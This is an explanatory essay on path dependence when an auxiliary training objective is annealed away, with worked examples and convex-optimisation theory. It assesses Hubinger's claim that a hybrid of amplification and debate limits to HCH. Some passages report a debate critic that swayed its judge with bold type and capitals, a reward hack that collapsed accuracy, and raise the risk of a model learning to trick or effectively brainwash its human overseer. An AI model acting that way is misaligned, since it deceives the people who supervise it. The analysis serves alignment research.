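# Path dependence when training blends and anneals between objectives

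## Changing mixtures of objectives and what counts as the same endpoint

Neural networks often train on more than one objective, and the balance between the objectives often shifts during training. Sometimes one objective is phased out, so the run finishes on the other alone. Training is path dependent when the finished model depends on how training got there as well as on the final objective. In that case, the dropped objective can change which model the run produces, as well as how quickly it trains.

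Suppose two copies of a language model start from the same weights and train for 15,000 steps. The first trains both to imitate answers that people wrote and to earn reward for its own answers. The two objectives have equal weight at the start, but the reward term shrinks steadily to zero at step 10,000, leaving only imitation for the last 5,000 steps. The second copy trains on imitation throughout. Saying that a hybrid scheme "limits to" one of its parts, as a 2020 claim about mixing amplification with debate does, requires the two copies to end as the same model. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "the same" means.

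### The training terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss L by repeatedly moving the weights θ a small step against the slope of L: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, or learning rate.

Language models are trained in several stages, with changes to the data or the objective. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token loss but applies it to prompts paired with good responses, counting only the response tokens. This is the "imitation" in the example above. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences,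 and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one.

Ordinary RLHF already mixes two objectives, because it usually combines a reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, a primer on language-model post-training, notes that the reference is typically the model at the end of SFT, and that the DPO loss is derived from the same combination of reward and penalty.

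### Weight schedules

Call the objective that the run ends on the target objective, L_target, and the one that is present for only part of the run the auxiliary objective, L_aux. At step t, training lowers

L_target + λ(t)·L_aux

where the weight schedule λ(t) sets how much the auxiliary objective counts. Lowering λ(t) over training is annealing. In the opening example imitation is the target and reward is the auxiliary, and the imitation-only copy is the fixed-objective run.

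| Schedule | λ(t) | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | λ₀ | Joint training; the auxiliary never leaves |
| Step | λ₀ before step T, then 0 | A fixed mixture, then the target alone |
| Linear | λ₀(1 − t/T) before step T, then 0 | A steady fade, then the target alone |
| Exponential | λ₀·e^(−t/τ) | Loses the same fraction each step and never quite reaches 0 |

Sequential training, with one objective first and then the other, fits this formula awkwardly, since λ would have to be infinite during the first stage. The form (1 − μ)·L_target + μ·L_aux, with μ = λ/(1 + λ), handles it better. The two forms differ only in the overall size of the gradient, which works like a change of learning rate. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the second form for language models in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, and point out that SFT followed by reinforcement learning is a schedule in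 which μ jumps from 1 to 0. Their own method lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 steps (λ from 9 to about 0.05) and holds it there. The run never trains on the target objective alone, so strictly speaking it is joint training with an unusual beginning.

In practice, training usually does the reverse of the opening example, fading out imitation and keeping reward. *TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds an imitation gradient to a reinforcement learning gradient and reduces the imitation weight linearly to zero. It applies imitation only to tasks on which all eight of the model's attempts failed. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 80.9% of the time, against 74.4% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without imitation. The model still benefited from the faded objective when training stopped, but the plain run might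 have caught up with more steps, a possibility that most comparisons of this kind leave open. Joint training may not bring the same benefit, since *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) reports that a constant-weight sum of reward and imitation can end with lower reward.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how long their models' answers were, and here the size of the detour matters. Reinforcement learning alone took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to an average of 1,423 tokens per maths answer. A single pass of imitation on the output of a much wordier model sent the average to 9,966, and reinforcement learning afterwards brought it back to 1,322. A more thorough imitation phase gave 8,442 tokens before reinforcement learning and still 4,830 after it. All three runs had the same starting model and the same final objective. The light detour left hardly a mark on length, while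 the heavy one more than tripled it. (The heavy-detour model also scored better than the one with reinforcement learning alone, 58.4 against 52.1 on the AMC competition problems, so the two runs had not reached equal performance either.)

### Four standards of sameness

The loosest standard is equal target loss, meaning that the two models do equally well on the objective both runs ended with. When convergence theorems guarantee that two runs reach the same endpoint, it is usually in this sense.

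The strictest criterion for the same endpoint is equal weights up to symmetry. Two networks that meet it compute the same function. The criterion allows for symmetry because different weights can encode the same function. In the simplest case, given in the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

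Real training runs rarely meet this standard, even when they are nearly identical. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, altered as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Early alterations reliably led the two networks to different basins (regions of weight space that lead to different minima), but the effect of an alteration shrank quickly as training went on. They also compared the networks after matching up their neurons, to allow for differences in neuron order. Sometimes reordering neurons within a layer cannot remove the difference. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared how small language models that differ only in their random starting weights resolve ambiguous words. The models' performance developed in much the same way, but the attention heads responsible (components that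 carry information between words) were in different layers.

An intermediate standard is equal outputs on the training inputs. Models that meet it have equal target loss, but models with equal target loss may not meet it, because they can make the same number of mistakes in different places. For language models, researchers usually test a similar standard, agreement on fresh text or on benchmark questions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models at five sizes with ten random seeds each, where the seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Apart from two outlier runs, accuracy barely varied between seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger models seem to agree more across seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of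 Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between models' next-token predictions. Models from different seeds first converged, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, though the smaller models never reached the last stage.

The remaining standard is equal off-distribution behaviour, meaning that the models act alike on inputs unlike those they trained on. Anyone who hopes a hybrid scheme will inherit the safety properties of its target method needs the models to meet this standard, and equal loss does not guarantee that they do.

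A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Feature r is 1 if the two sentences agree on who does what to whom, and feature w is 1 if every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The model outputs a·r + b·w, where 1 means "follows" and 0 means "does not follow". In the training data, both features are 1 when the second sentence follows and 0 when it does not, so the squared error is zero for any weights with a + b = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises the two weights equally and stops at (½, ½).

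Suppose we temporarily add an auxiliary objective made of counterexamples, which are pairs with r = 0 and w = 1 where the right answer is no. The two losses together have a single minimum, at (1, 0). If we remove the auxiliary objective after training reaches that point, the weights don't move, because the target loss and its gradient are already zero. If we remove it sooner, the weights settle somewhere between the earlier endpoint and (1, 0). The model that reached (1, 0) and the one trained only on the target both have zero target loss and give identical outputs on every target training input. But when asked whether "the judge thanked the nurse" implies that the nurse thanked the judge, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs ½.

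Something similar happens in full-sized networks, even without an auxiliary objective. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on a standard collection of such sentence pairs. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and in the order of the examples. On new pairs from the same source, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On pairs that swapped subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a similar contrast in speech recognition. Word error rates across six seeds differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the first set of recordings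 had the highest on the second.

### Path dependence, random seeds and deliberate nudges

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training and its dynamics. For fading objectives, the definition must also require that the final objective stays fixed, because otherwise any change of goal would count as path dependence.

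They break the idea into eight properties, which they suspect, but have not proved, tend to go together. Three of these bear directly on weight schedules. Variance across runs is how much finished models differ when only the seed changes. Sensitivity to early interventions is how much a small change early in training, such as a little human feedback, alters the final model. An auxiliary objective that fades to zero is such an intervention. Survival of circuits is whether groups of connected units that form early, each carrying out some part of the task, last to the end of training. If the reward term builds a circuit and nothing in the imitation loss penalises it, the circuit can remain after the reward term is gone. But later training sometimes replaces early circuits wholesale, and Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which usually happens.

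The replies to their post contain a good argument that variance across seeds, the easiest of the three to measure, cannot stand in for the other two. One commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another took the bet and offered a small experiment. A two-layer network trained on toy data without a regulariser (here, an added penalty on the size of the weights) settles on one decision boundary. If the same network is trained with the penalty for about 100 steps and then without it, a different boundary appears and persists for at least 5,000 more steps. In the notation above, this is a step schedule with the penalty as L_aux.

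Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts lead to the same outcome. Random sampling would almost never find the exception, but finding it deliberately takes only about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. A hundred gradient steps on a different loss can easily provide that much. Random seeds sample the places where training tends to go when nobody steers it, so they can miss outcomes that a schedule steers it toward.

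The first commenter accepted this but objected to the term, preferring to keep "path dependence" for cases where the path matters across ordinary random starts. For weight schedules the broader usage is more useful, because choosing a schedule means choosing a nudge. Even on the narrower question, agreement across seeds is weaker evidence than it appears. If ten out of ten seeds reach the same outcome, the 95% confidence bound still allows about a quarter of all seeds to reach a different one.

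Training on one objective first can have a lasting or a temporary effect on a network, depending on how it is trained afterwards. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes training image classifiers on random labels and then on the true ones. The networks fit the true labels perfectly but generalise badly, unlike networks trained from an ordinary random start. Using a similar procedure, *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a network with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Both papers also found ways to undo the damage while training on the true labels. The 2019 paper combined a weight penalty with randomly altered copies of the images. The 2021 paper deliberately added noise to the labels, which brought accuracy to within 1% of a normal run.

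Seed variance still matters as the baseline for comparing runs. If changing a single weight can send a run to a different basin, then a scheduled run and a fixed-objective run will end with different weights even if the schedule had no effect. A fair test needs several seeds for each condition, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread within them. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model generates its own training data. Two models that enter the final phase with different behaviors will train on different examples, even though the objective is nominally the same.

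## The claim that a hybrid training scheme limits to its target method

*Synthesizing amplification and debate* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training a question-answering model both to imitate humans and to win debates, then fading out the debates. The post briefly claims that this procedure can "limit to HCH", an idealised question-answerer made entirely of humans. Imitation without debates should also approach HCH, so the claim implies that the debates can help training without changing where it ends.

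### Amplification, debate and HCH

Amplification and debate are both ways of training models on questions too hard for a person to answer or check alone. In amplification, the person gets help from the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which the person splits a question into smaller ones, puts those to copies of the model, and combines the replies. If M is the model, Amp(M) is the person working with it. M is trained to predict Amp(M)'s answers. As M gets better, Amp(M) usually does too, so M's training target keeps changing. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification.

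Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A hand-written algorithm replaced the person who would split each question into easier ones. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers. This suggests that training can work even when its target keeps changing, at least when someone already knows how to split the questions.

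If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, the two would give the same answers and further imitation would change nothing, so M would be a fixed point of Amp. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for the paper's title, and describes it as a machine that answers each question exactly as a particular person would if that person could consult the machine. This is equivalent to a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

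Hubinger (2020) writes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitative amplification "limits to the fixed point" of Amp, and adds in a footnote that this requires infinite data, model size and training time.

Debate instead uses zero-sum competition. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two copies of a model propose answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. If one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, the first can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty wins when both sides play well.

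Strictly speaking, the hope concerns Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why a model playing against itself should reach one. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because neither is lying, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying.

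Debate training has since had some success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one language model to solve maths problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a third as judge. This closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the correct answers. But the critic also tried to sway the judge with bold type and capital letters. In preliminary runs with no length limit on its criticisms, it fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed. A debate phase can evidently teach persuasion as well as honesty, so it matters whether its effects persist after the debate reward is removed.

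### The hybrid training loop

The hybrid holds its debates between copies of Amp(M), so a human helps to write each argument. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a question from the training distribution.
2. Ask Amp(M) for the next argument, given the arguments so far. Record the argument along with a trace of how the model arrived at it, so that later debaters can inspect the trace with transparency tools.
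3. Ask Amp(M) whether that argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, return to step 2.
4. Ask Amp(M) whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments were more helpful. This decides the winner.
5. Update M using a debate reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, a penalty for catastrophic behaviour as assessed by Amp(M), and an imitation loss. The imitation loss is the distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s answers to the questions asked along the way.

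Hubinger gives three ways of combining the debate reward with the imitation loss. The simplest is a weighted sum, L_target + λ(t)·L_aux, with imitation as the target and debate as the auxiliary. The second maximises the debate reward while holding imitation to some baseline standard, and the third makes the imitation loss part of the reward.

The post supports mixing the objectives, rather than training on them in turn, by quoting Christiano, who preferred joint training for a related scheme with a separate agent and question-answerer. Christiano argued that if question-answering were trained only afterwards, it could not draw on regularities in the main task, and the answers would be less intelligent than the agent they were supposed to explain.

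The post then offers two ways to make the whole procedure limit to HCH. The first is to anneal the losses until only imitation remains. (Annealing in the other direction would leave only debate.)

The second way is to stop every debate after the first argument. With no opposing argument to beat, the debate reward provides no training signal and only imitation is left. Hubinger likes that this can happen without anyone setting a schedule, because debates will be short when amplification is already giving good answers and long when it isn't. The drawback is that Amp(M) itself determines when an answer is good enough, so a wrong but persuasive first answer could end the debate before anyone rebuts it.

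### What Hubinger concluded, and what Shah doubted

Hubinger concludes that the hybrid is probably "outer aligned at optimum", or at least about as likely to be as pure imitative amplification. A loss is outer aligned at optimum if every model that minimises it is at least trying to do what we want. Inner alignment is the separate question of whether training will produce a model that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger is much less confident about this, calling it "still quite questionable" and likely to depend on the available transparency tools.

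Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), questioned it in the comments. Shah said the usual case for debate is that self-play converges to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so one can analyse the equilibrium and ignore the training process. Shah saw nothing in the hybrid that would enforce that convergence. Hubinger replied that the debate game itself was unchanged, and that self-play would find the equilibrium as usual if the designer annealed towards debate. Otherwise, Hubinger said, the debate reward was just one part of the loss.

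Shah continued to question this because the humans inside Amp(M) don't behave as if they were playing a zero-sum game. Suppose you are advising someone on rock-paper-scissors, and they play rock a third of the time when you recommend paper. To get them to play each move equally often, you should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The best advice differs from the best play, so the usual argument for honesty at equilibrium might not apply. Hubinger wasn't too worried, since the aim was mostly to end at amplification, and expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in the limit.

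This is a reasonable answer about the end of training, but it doesn't cover the earlier phase. The debates are meant to draw out arguments nobody would otherwise have thought of and to help catch deception. If they are far from equilibrium while the reward is on, they may teach M other habits, and annealing helps only if imitation then removes those habits.

The reason for adding the debate reward creates a further difficulty. Shah guessed that it was there because M would never imitate perfectly, and Hubinger agreed. As the *Alignment Newsletter* explains, an imperfect imitator must make some errors, and an imitation loss doesn't necessarily encourage the least harmful ones, whereas a reward does. But an imperfect imitator never reaches HCH. And once the reward has gone, nothing in the final objective favours graceful errors, so they will last only if the endpoint still depends on the earlier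 phase. The hybrid might still be useful without path dependence, for example if debate simply gets M to HCH faster. (Shah also suspected that a simpler algorithm, without debate, would have the same advantages.)

A few months later, Hubinger's overview covered a more general form of the scheme, in which the auxiliary can be any reinforcement learning task. It repeats that annealing towards imitation "yields HCH as the limit", but later says it is "unclear what happens" to abilities learned from the reward once the reward is annealed away. Those abilities can survive only if HCH has them too, and probably only if success on the reward task correlates closely with good imitation of HCH. Debate is one of the tasks Hubinger thinks might qualify. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about the optimum of the loss and the second is about what training does.

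### Five premises

The post doesn't spell out why a run that ends on imitation should end at HCH. The following premises are a reconstruction, not Hubinger's own. Together they would support the strong reading of the claim, that the hybrid run produces the same model as imitation alone would have.

1. The auxiliary weight reaches zero.
2. Training then continues until the target loss is minimised.
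3. The minimiser is unique in the respects that matter, or training selects it by a rule that ignores history.
4. The target itself does not depend on history.
5. Agreement on the training questions extends to other inputs.

The post argues directly only for premise 1, which the schedule's designer can make true. The footnote in Hubinger's overview assumes unlimited training on all possible inputs, which grants premises 2 and 5. This assumption also grants most of premise 3, because if every possible question has a fixed right answer, all perfect predictors compute the same function, even if their weights differ. With finite data, the faded objective can influence which of several equally good functions training finds, as it did in the two-weight model of sentence pairs.

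The overview acknowledges this problem in a related case, when it compares two versions of imitative amplification. In one, an overseer inspects the model from time to time, and in the other, the overseer's assessment is part of the training loss. Hubinger expects both to have the same theoretical limit if some model can imitate HCH perfectly and also convince the overseer that it is safe. But that limit assumes an infinite training distribution, and the two versions could behave quite differently on finite data. The same caution should apply to a debate reward that fades to zero.

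Outer alignment at optimum is a much weaker property. It concerns every model that minimises the loss, whether or not training would ever find one, so it doesn't depend on premise 2. It depends on premise 1 only to identify the loss, and sometimes not even for that. In a related scheme where M also learns to help a human predict a separate agent, Hubinger points out that the imitation loss need only keep some weight, as long as HCH can do the prediction task perfectly. This works because a model that minimises every loss at once also minimises any weighted sum of them.

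The optimum claim covers all inputs from the start, so it doesn't need good behaviour to extend from training questions to new ones. It also doesn't need a unique minimiser or a target independent of history, because it allows any number of optimal models as long as every one is acceptable. That condition is hard to meet if Amp has more than one fixed point. Hubinger's case for HCH depends on HCH being a tree of humans whose instructions we can control. If there are many fixed points, the case has to cover all of them, including any that the debates made more likely.

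### When the target depends on the model

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because most training data has fixed labels. A photograph of a cat keeps its label whatever the network predicts. In amplification, the label is the answer a human gives just after consulting the model, so two training runs can have different target answers for the same question.

Let M₀ be the model at the moment the debate reward reaches zero. After one perfect round of imitation, the new model answers as the human would after consulting M₀. After n rounds, it answers like a tower of n humans with M₀ at the bottom. The debates can permanently affect the target only through M₀, and only if someone in the tower relies on M₀'s answers.

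Suppose the question is "What is 17 + 25 + 31 + 46?" and the human can add two numbers unaided but not four. The human asks the model for 17 + 25 and for 31 + 46, then adds the replies. Suppose also that M₀ wrongly gives 50 for the first sum, 70 for the second and 120 for the whole. In the first round, the human answers both two-number questions alone, so the model learns 42 and 77. But the human answers the full question using M₀'s replies and gets 120. In the second round, the improved model gives the human 42 and 77, and the human answers 119. From then on the target is 119, regardless of M₀'s answers.

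The same reasoning works for deeper questions. If every question eventually splits into ones the human can answer alone, those answers are fixed, which fixes the answers one level up, and so on to the top. So there is only one fixed point, and premise 4 holds in the limit. In practice, the training questions must include the subquestions, as Christiano and colleagues also require. Otherwise M₀'s old answers to untrained subquestions could keep affecting the target.

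Now suppose the question is "Is it ever right to tell a dying patient a comforting lie?" and the human, who doesn't know, asks the model the same question and repeats its answer. If M answers yes with probability p, so does Amp(M), so the imitation loss and its gradient are zero for every p. Suppose M started at p = 0.5 and the debates pushed it to 0.9 before they ended. The hybrid run then ends at 0.9 and the imitation-only run ends at 0.5. Both models imitate Amp perfectly and satisfy the definition of HCH. Neither more training nor more data of the same kind will bring them together, because the human only repeats the model's own answer to this question.

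Most people would do something in between. Suppose the human, left alone, would say yes with probability h. With the model available, the human repeats its answer a fraction c of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Amp(M) then says yes with probability

a = (1 − c)·h + c·p

If we simplify by adjusting p directly, a gradient step on the squared error ½(p − a)², with a held fixed as the label, gives

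p ← p + η(a − p) = p + η(1 − c)(h − p)

For any c below 1, the only fixed point is p = h, so history doesn't matter in the limit. But each step multiplies the gap between p and h by 1 − η(1 − c), so the gap closes slowly when c is near 1. With η = 0.01 and 5,000 steps of pure imitation, as in the opening example, practically none of the gap remains if c = 0, 0.7% remains if c = 0.9, and 61% remains if c = 0.99. In the last case the target is well defined, but the run stops long before reaching it, so premise 2 is the one that fails.

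Some features of the scheme could increase c. In Hubinger's overview, M can stand in for the human on some fraction of questions to save human time, perhaps more often when M is confident. If M answers those questions directly, the label is M's own answer. If a debate phase left M confidently wrong, training would then correct those errors more slowly.

Debate also rewards answers that persuade people, and a persuaded human is more likely to repeat what the model said. The overview acknowledges that training M to influence a human's behaviour could encourage it to trick the human. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* described an extreme version, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Such an answer would also be a fixed point, but not the intended one.

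Hubinger's reply to Shah that M and Amp(M) will become nearly the same has a similar problem. They might converge because M has learned everything the human can contribute, or because the human has nothing to contribute and defers to M. The imitation loss is low in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which has happened.

Christiano accepted the underlying point in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*. If the chain of queries never reaches a question that the human answers alone, HCH "isn't uniquely defined" even for a particular human, and ruling out a bad solution takes deliberate work. Other commenters suggested that the human could rule one out by consulting the machine only about questions that are in some sense smaller than the original, or by passing along a record of how far the question has been subdivided. The record would help with longer loops, in which question A leads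 to B, B to C, and C back to A.

But banning repeated questions outright may be unnecessary. In the shortest-path task of Christiano and colleagues, the algorithm playing the human answers "What is the first vertex on the path from x to y?" by asking the model the same question. It also considers an alternative, sometimes a random neighbour of x, and checks that both candidates are adjacent to x. If they are, it uses the model's distance estimates to choose between them. The check and the random alternative add information that the model didn't supply, so a better answer can replace a worse one.

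A stricter remedy for questions that nobody knows how to check would be to give every question a budget, lower it by one at each consultation, and require the human to answer alone when it reaches zero. Each question then has a single answer that doesn't depend on M₀. But in the dying patient's case, that answer is only the unaided opinion of someone who didn't know what to say.

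## Theory for convex losses: what a fading second objective leaves behind

In amplification the target moves with the model, which makes it hard to isolate what the faded reward contributes. Mathematicians have mostly held the target fixed, and they have proved the most when both losses are convex. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. All local minima of such a loss are equally low, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor one. But a convex loss can have many minimisers, as the loss in the two-weight model of sentence pairs did.

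Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the theorems below don't apply to them directly. The theorems are still a useful test of the idea that a faded objective leaves no trace, because that idea should be most likely to hold for convex losses.

### Two weights and one training example

Cabot (2004), in *The Steepest Descent Dynamical System with Control. Applications to Constrained Minimization*, analysed gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. The model's weights w then follow the flow

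w′(t) = −∇L_target(w) − λ(t)·∇L_aux(w)

where t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and λ(t) never rises and tends to zero. Cabot wanted a way to solve constrained problems, in which one looks for the point that minimises L_aux among all the minimisers of L_target. So the lasting influence of the auxiliary objective, a possible side effect for anyone annealing away a helper loss, was the purpose of the method.

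A small example shows most of what can happen. A model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training input is (1, 1), with label 2. The target loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which is zero on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The auxiliary loss is ½[(w₁ − 3)² + w₂²], which pulls the weights towards (3, 0). Training starts at (0, 0).

The target pushes both weights by the same amount, so it never changes their difference, u = w₁ − w₂. Only the auxiliary loss does that. Subtracting one line of the flow from the other gives

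u′ = −λ(t)·(u − 3)

and therefore u ends at 3(1 − e^(−Λ)), where Λ = ∫λ(t)dt is the total auxiliary weight over the whole run. Meanwhile the target brings the sum w₁ + w₂ to 2. The sum and the difference together fix the endpoint.

| λ(t) | Λ | Endpoint (w₁, w₂) | Output on the new input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| e^(−t) | 1 | (1.95, 0.05) | 1.90 |
| 1 − t/10 until t = 10, then 0 | 5 | (2.49, −0.49) | 2.98 |
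| 1/(1 + t) | infinite | (2.5, −0.5) | 3 |

All four runs finish with zero target loss, but the gentlest fade leaves the largest mark on the new input.

### Slow fades hand the choice to the auxiliary loss

Cabot calls λ a slow control when Λ is infinite. If both losses are convex and the model has finitely many weights that stay bounded during training, a run with a slow control approaches the target minimisers with the lowest auxiliary loss. The weights stay bounded if either loss grows without limit in every direction. In the example, the only such minimiser is (2.5, −0.5), the point on the line nearest to (3, 0).

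The idea of the proof is to change the clock. Let s be the auxiliary weight accumulated so far, so that s advances quickly while λ is large and slowly once λ is small. Measured on this clock, the flow becomes

dw/ds = −∇L_aux(w) − (1/λ)·∇L_target(w)

Now the auxiliary loss has a constant weight of 1, and the target's weight grows without limit. In the long run the target acts as a hard constraint, and training has enough time to reach the point within that constraint that minimises the auxiliary loss. The theorem requires Λ to be infinite because otherwise the clock stops at a finite time.

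Cabot built on work by Attouch and Cominetti, who studied descent on a family of strictly convex losses as a parameter shrinks to zero in *A dynamical approach to convex minimization coupling approximation with the steepest descent* (1996). Their result implies that when the auxiliary loss is ½‖w‖², the usual penalty on the size of the weights, a slow fade ends at the target's minimiser with the smallest norm, whatever the starting point.

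*Tikhonov Regularization for Stochastic Convex Optimization in Hilbert Spaces* (Maulen-Soto, Fadili and Attouch, 2024) credits a short proof for this penalty to Cominetti, Peypouquet and Sorin. The proof bounds the squared distance between the current weights and the eventual endpoint by the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance at the start, divided by e raised to the auxiliary weight accumulated so far. This term is the remaining influence of the starting point, and it vanishes when Λ is infinite. The second term measures how far from the final endpoint joint training at the current value of λ would end, averaged over the run so far, and it vanishes because λ tends to zero.

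The second term also indicates where slow fades go. For each constant λ, joint training has its own endpoint, and these endpoints form a curve. In the example, the curve passes through (2.67, −0.33) at λ = 1 and (2.52, −0.48) at λ = 0.1, and it ends at (2.5, −0.5) as λ approaches zero. A slow fade follows this curve to its end, so it finishes where joint training with a tiny constant weight would finish, which is generally not where training on the target alone ends. Following the curve can take a long time. Attouch, Chbani and Riahi (2022), in *Accelerated gradient methods with strong convergence to the minimum norm minimizer*, mention a smooth convex loss for which the curve is infinitely long.

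A slow fade removes the dependence on the starting point and on the details of the schedule. But in the example, it also moves the endpoint as far from the fixed-objective run as any fading schedule can. The slowly annealed hybrid therefore converges to its target method only in the sense that its target loss goes to zero.

Cabot proves that a slow fade converges to weights that minimise both losses, if such weights exist. A designer may want this, because a hybrid scheme with this property would keep everything learned from the auxiliary objective without raising the target loss. If several target minimisers tie for the lowest auxiliary loss, the run gets arbitrarily close to the set of tied minimisers, but Cabot left open whether it always converges to one of them.

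### Fast fades stop somewhere in between

If Λ is finite, the auxiliary loss fades too quickly to fully determine which minimiser of the target the weights reach. Cabot's theorem for this case assumes that the target is convex with at least one minimiser and that the run stays bounded. It concludes only that the weights converge to some minimiser of the target.

The proof tracks the distance from the weights to any chosen target minimiser. The target's gradient never increases this distance. The auxiliary gradient can, but only by a total of at most a constant times Λ over the whole run. Because the total increase is finite, the distance must converge. This is true for every target minimiser, so the weights must converge too.

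Cabot remarks that the limit "does not depend explicitly" on the auxiliary loss. It can still depend on it implicitly, along with the schedule and the starting point. If the example starts at a difference u₀ instead of zero, it ends at

u = 3 − (3 − u₀)·e^(−Λ)

From (0, 2), where u₀ = −2, training on the target alone never changes the parameters because the loss is already zero, so the model outputs −2 on the new input. With the schedule e^(−t), the output is 1.16 from the same start and 1.90 from (0, 0). With any slow fade, it is 3 from both starts.

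Practical schedules have a finite Λ. This is true of any schedule that reaches zero in finite time, and also of an exponential fade, which never reaches zero. Of the four schedules in the first section, only the constant one has an infinite Λ, and it doesn't fade. The result for slow fades therefore describes a limit that real runs can at best approximate.

How closely they do so depends on the learning rate. Consider again a linear fade from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps, followed by 5,000 steps on the target alone. In the two-weight model Λ is about 5,000 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 it is 5, and the auxiliary loss moves u 99% of the way from 0 to 3. With a learning rate of 0.00001 it is 0.05, and u moves about 5% of the way. In both cases the last 5,000 steps leave u exactly where it was, because the target has no opinion about it. (Language models train with optimisers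 that rescale each weight's steps, so these figures are only illustrative.)

An infinite Λ isn't much of a guarantee in practice either. The schedule 1/(t ln t), starting at t = 2, formally counts as a slow fade, but its total grows so little that 5% of the original gap would remain after a million units of time. Cabot plotted runs with this schedule, with 1/t and with 1/√t on a small constrained problem, and the slower fades strayed further from the target's minimisers along the way. A slower fade lowers the risk of missing the point that the auxiliary loss prefers, but it delays progress on the target.

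Real training is also noisy, because each step uses a random batch of data. Maulen-Soto and colleagues extended the result for a fading ½‖w‖² penalty to noisy gradients, but they needed the noise to die away fast enough and the fade to suit it. For noise that stays at a constant level, they proved only that training without the penalty brings the loss down to a region whose size depends on the noise.

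### Fading out and switching off can end differently

In the example so far, training on the auxiliary loss to convergence and then on the target gives the same endpoint as a slow fade. The first stage reaches (3, 0), and the second moves straight to the nearest point on the line, (2.5, −0.5). The two endpoints match only because the auxiliary loss penalises errors in both weights equally.

Suppose errors in w₁ count four times as much, so that the auxiliary loss is ½[4(w₁ − 3)² + w₂²]. Its minimum is still (3, 0), so two-stage training still ends at (2.5, −0.5). But a slow fade now ends at (2.8, −0.8), the point on the line with the lowest auxiliary loss. On the input (1, −1), the model outputs 3 after two-stage training and 3.6 after a slow fade.

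The runs differ because, once only the target remains, training moves the weights to the line by the shortest route, regardless of the auxiliary loss. During a slow fade, the auxiliary loss keeps correcting the route, so the run ends with a lower auxiliary loss, 0.4 compared with 0.625.

Step schedules fall between the two. If λ stays at 10 until training settles and then drops to zero, the final output on (1, −1) is 3.07. Holding λ at 1 instead gives 3.33, and holding it at 0.1 gives 3.56. In any of these runs, holding λ for longer can make Λ arbitrarily large without changing the output. A large Λ is therefore not enough to reproduce a slow fade, because λ also has to be small just before it reaches zero. Even with a convex loss and a long run, "we annealed the auxiliary loss to zero" is an incomplete description of a hybrid scheme.

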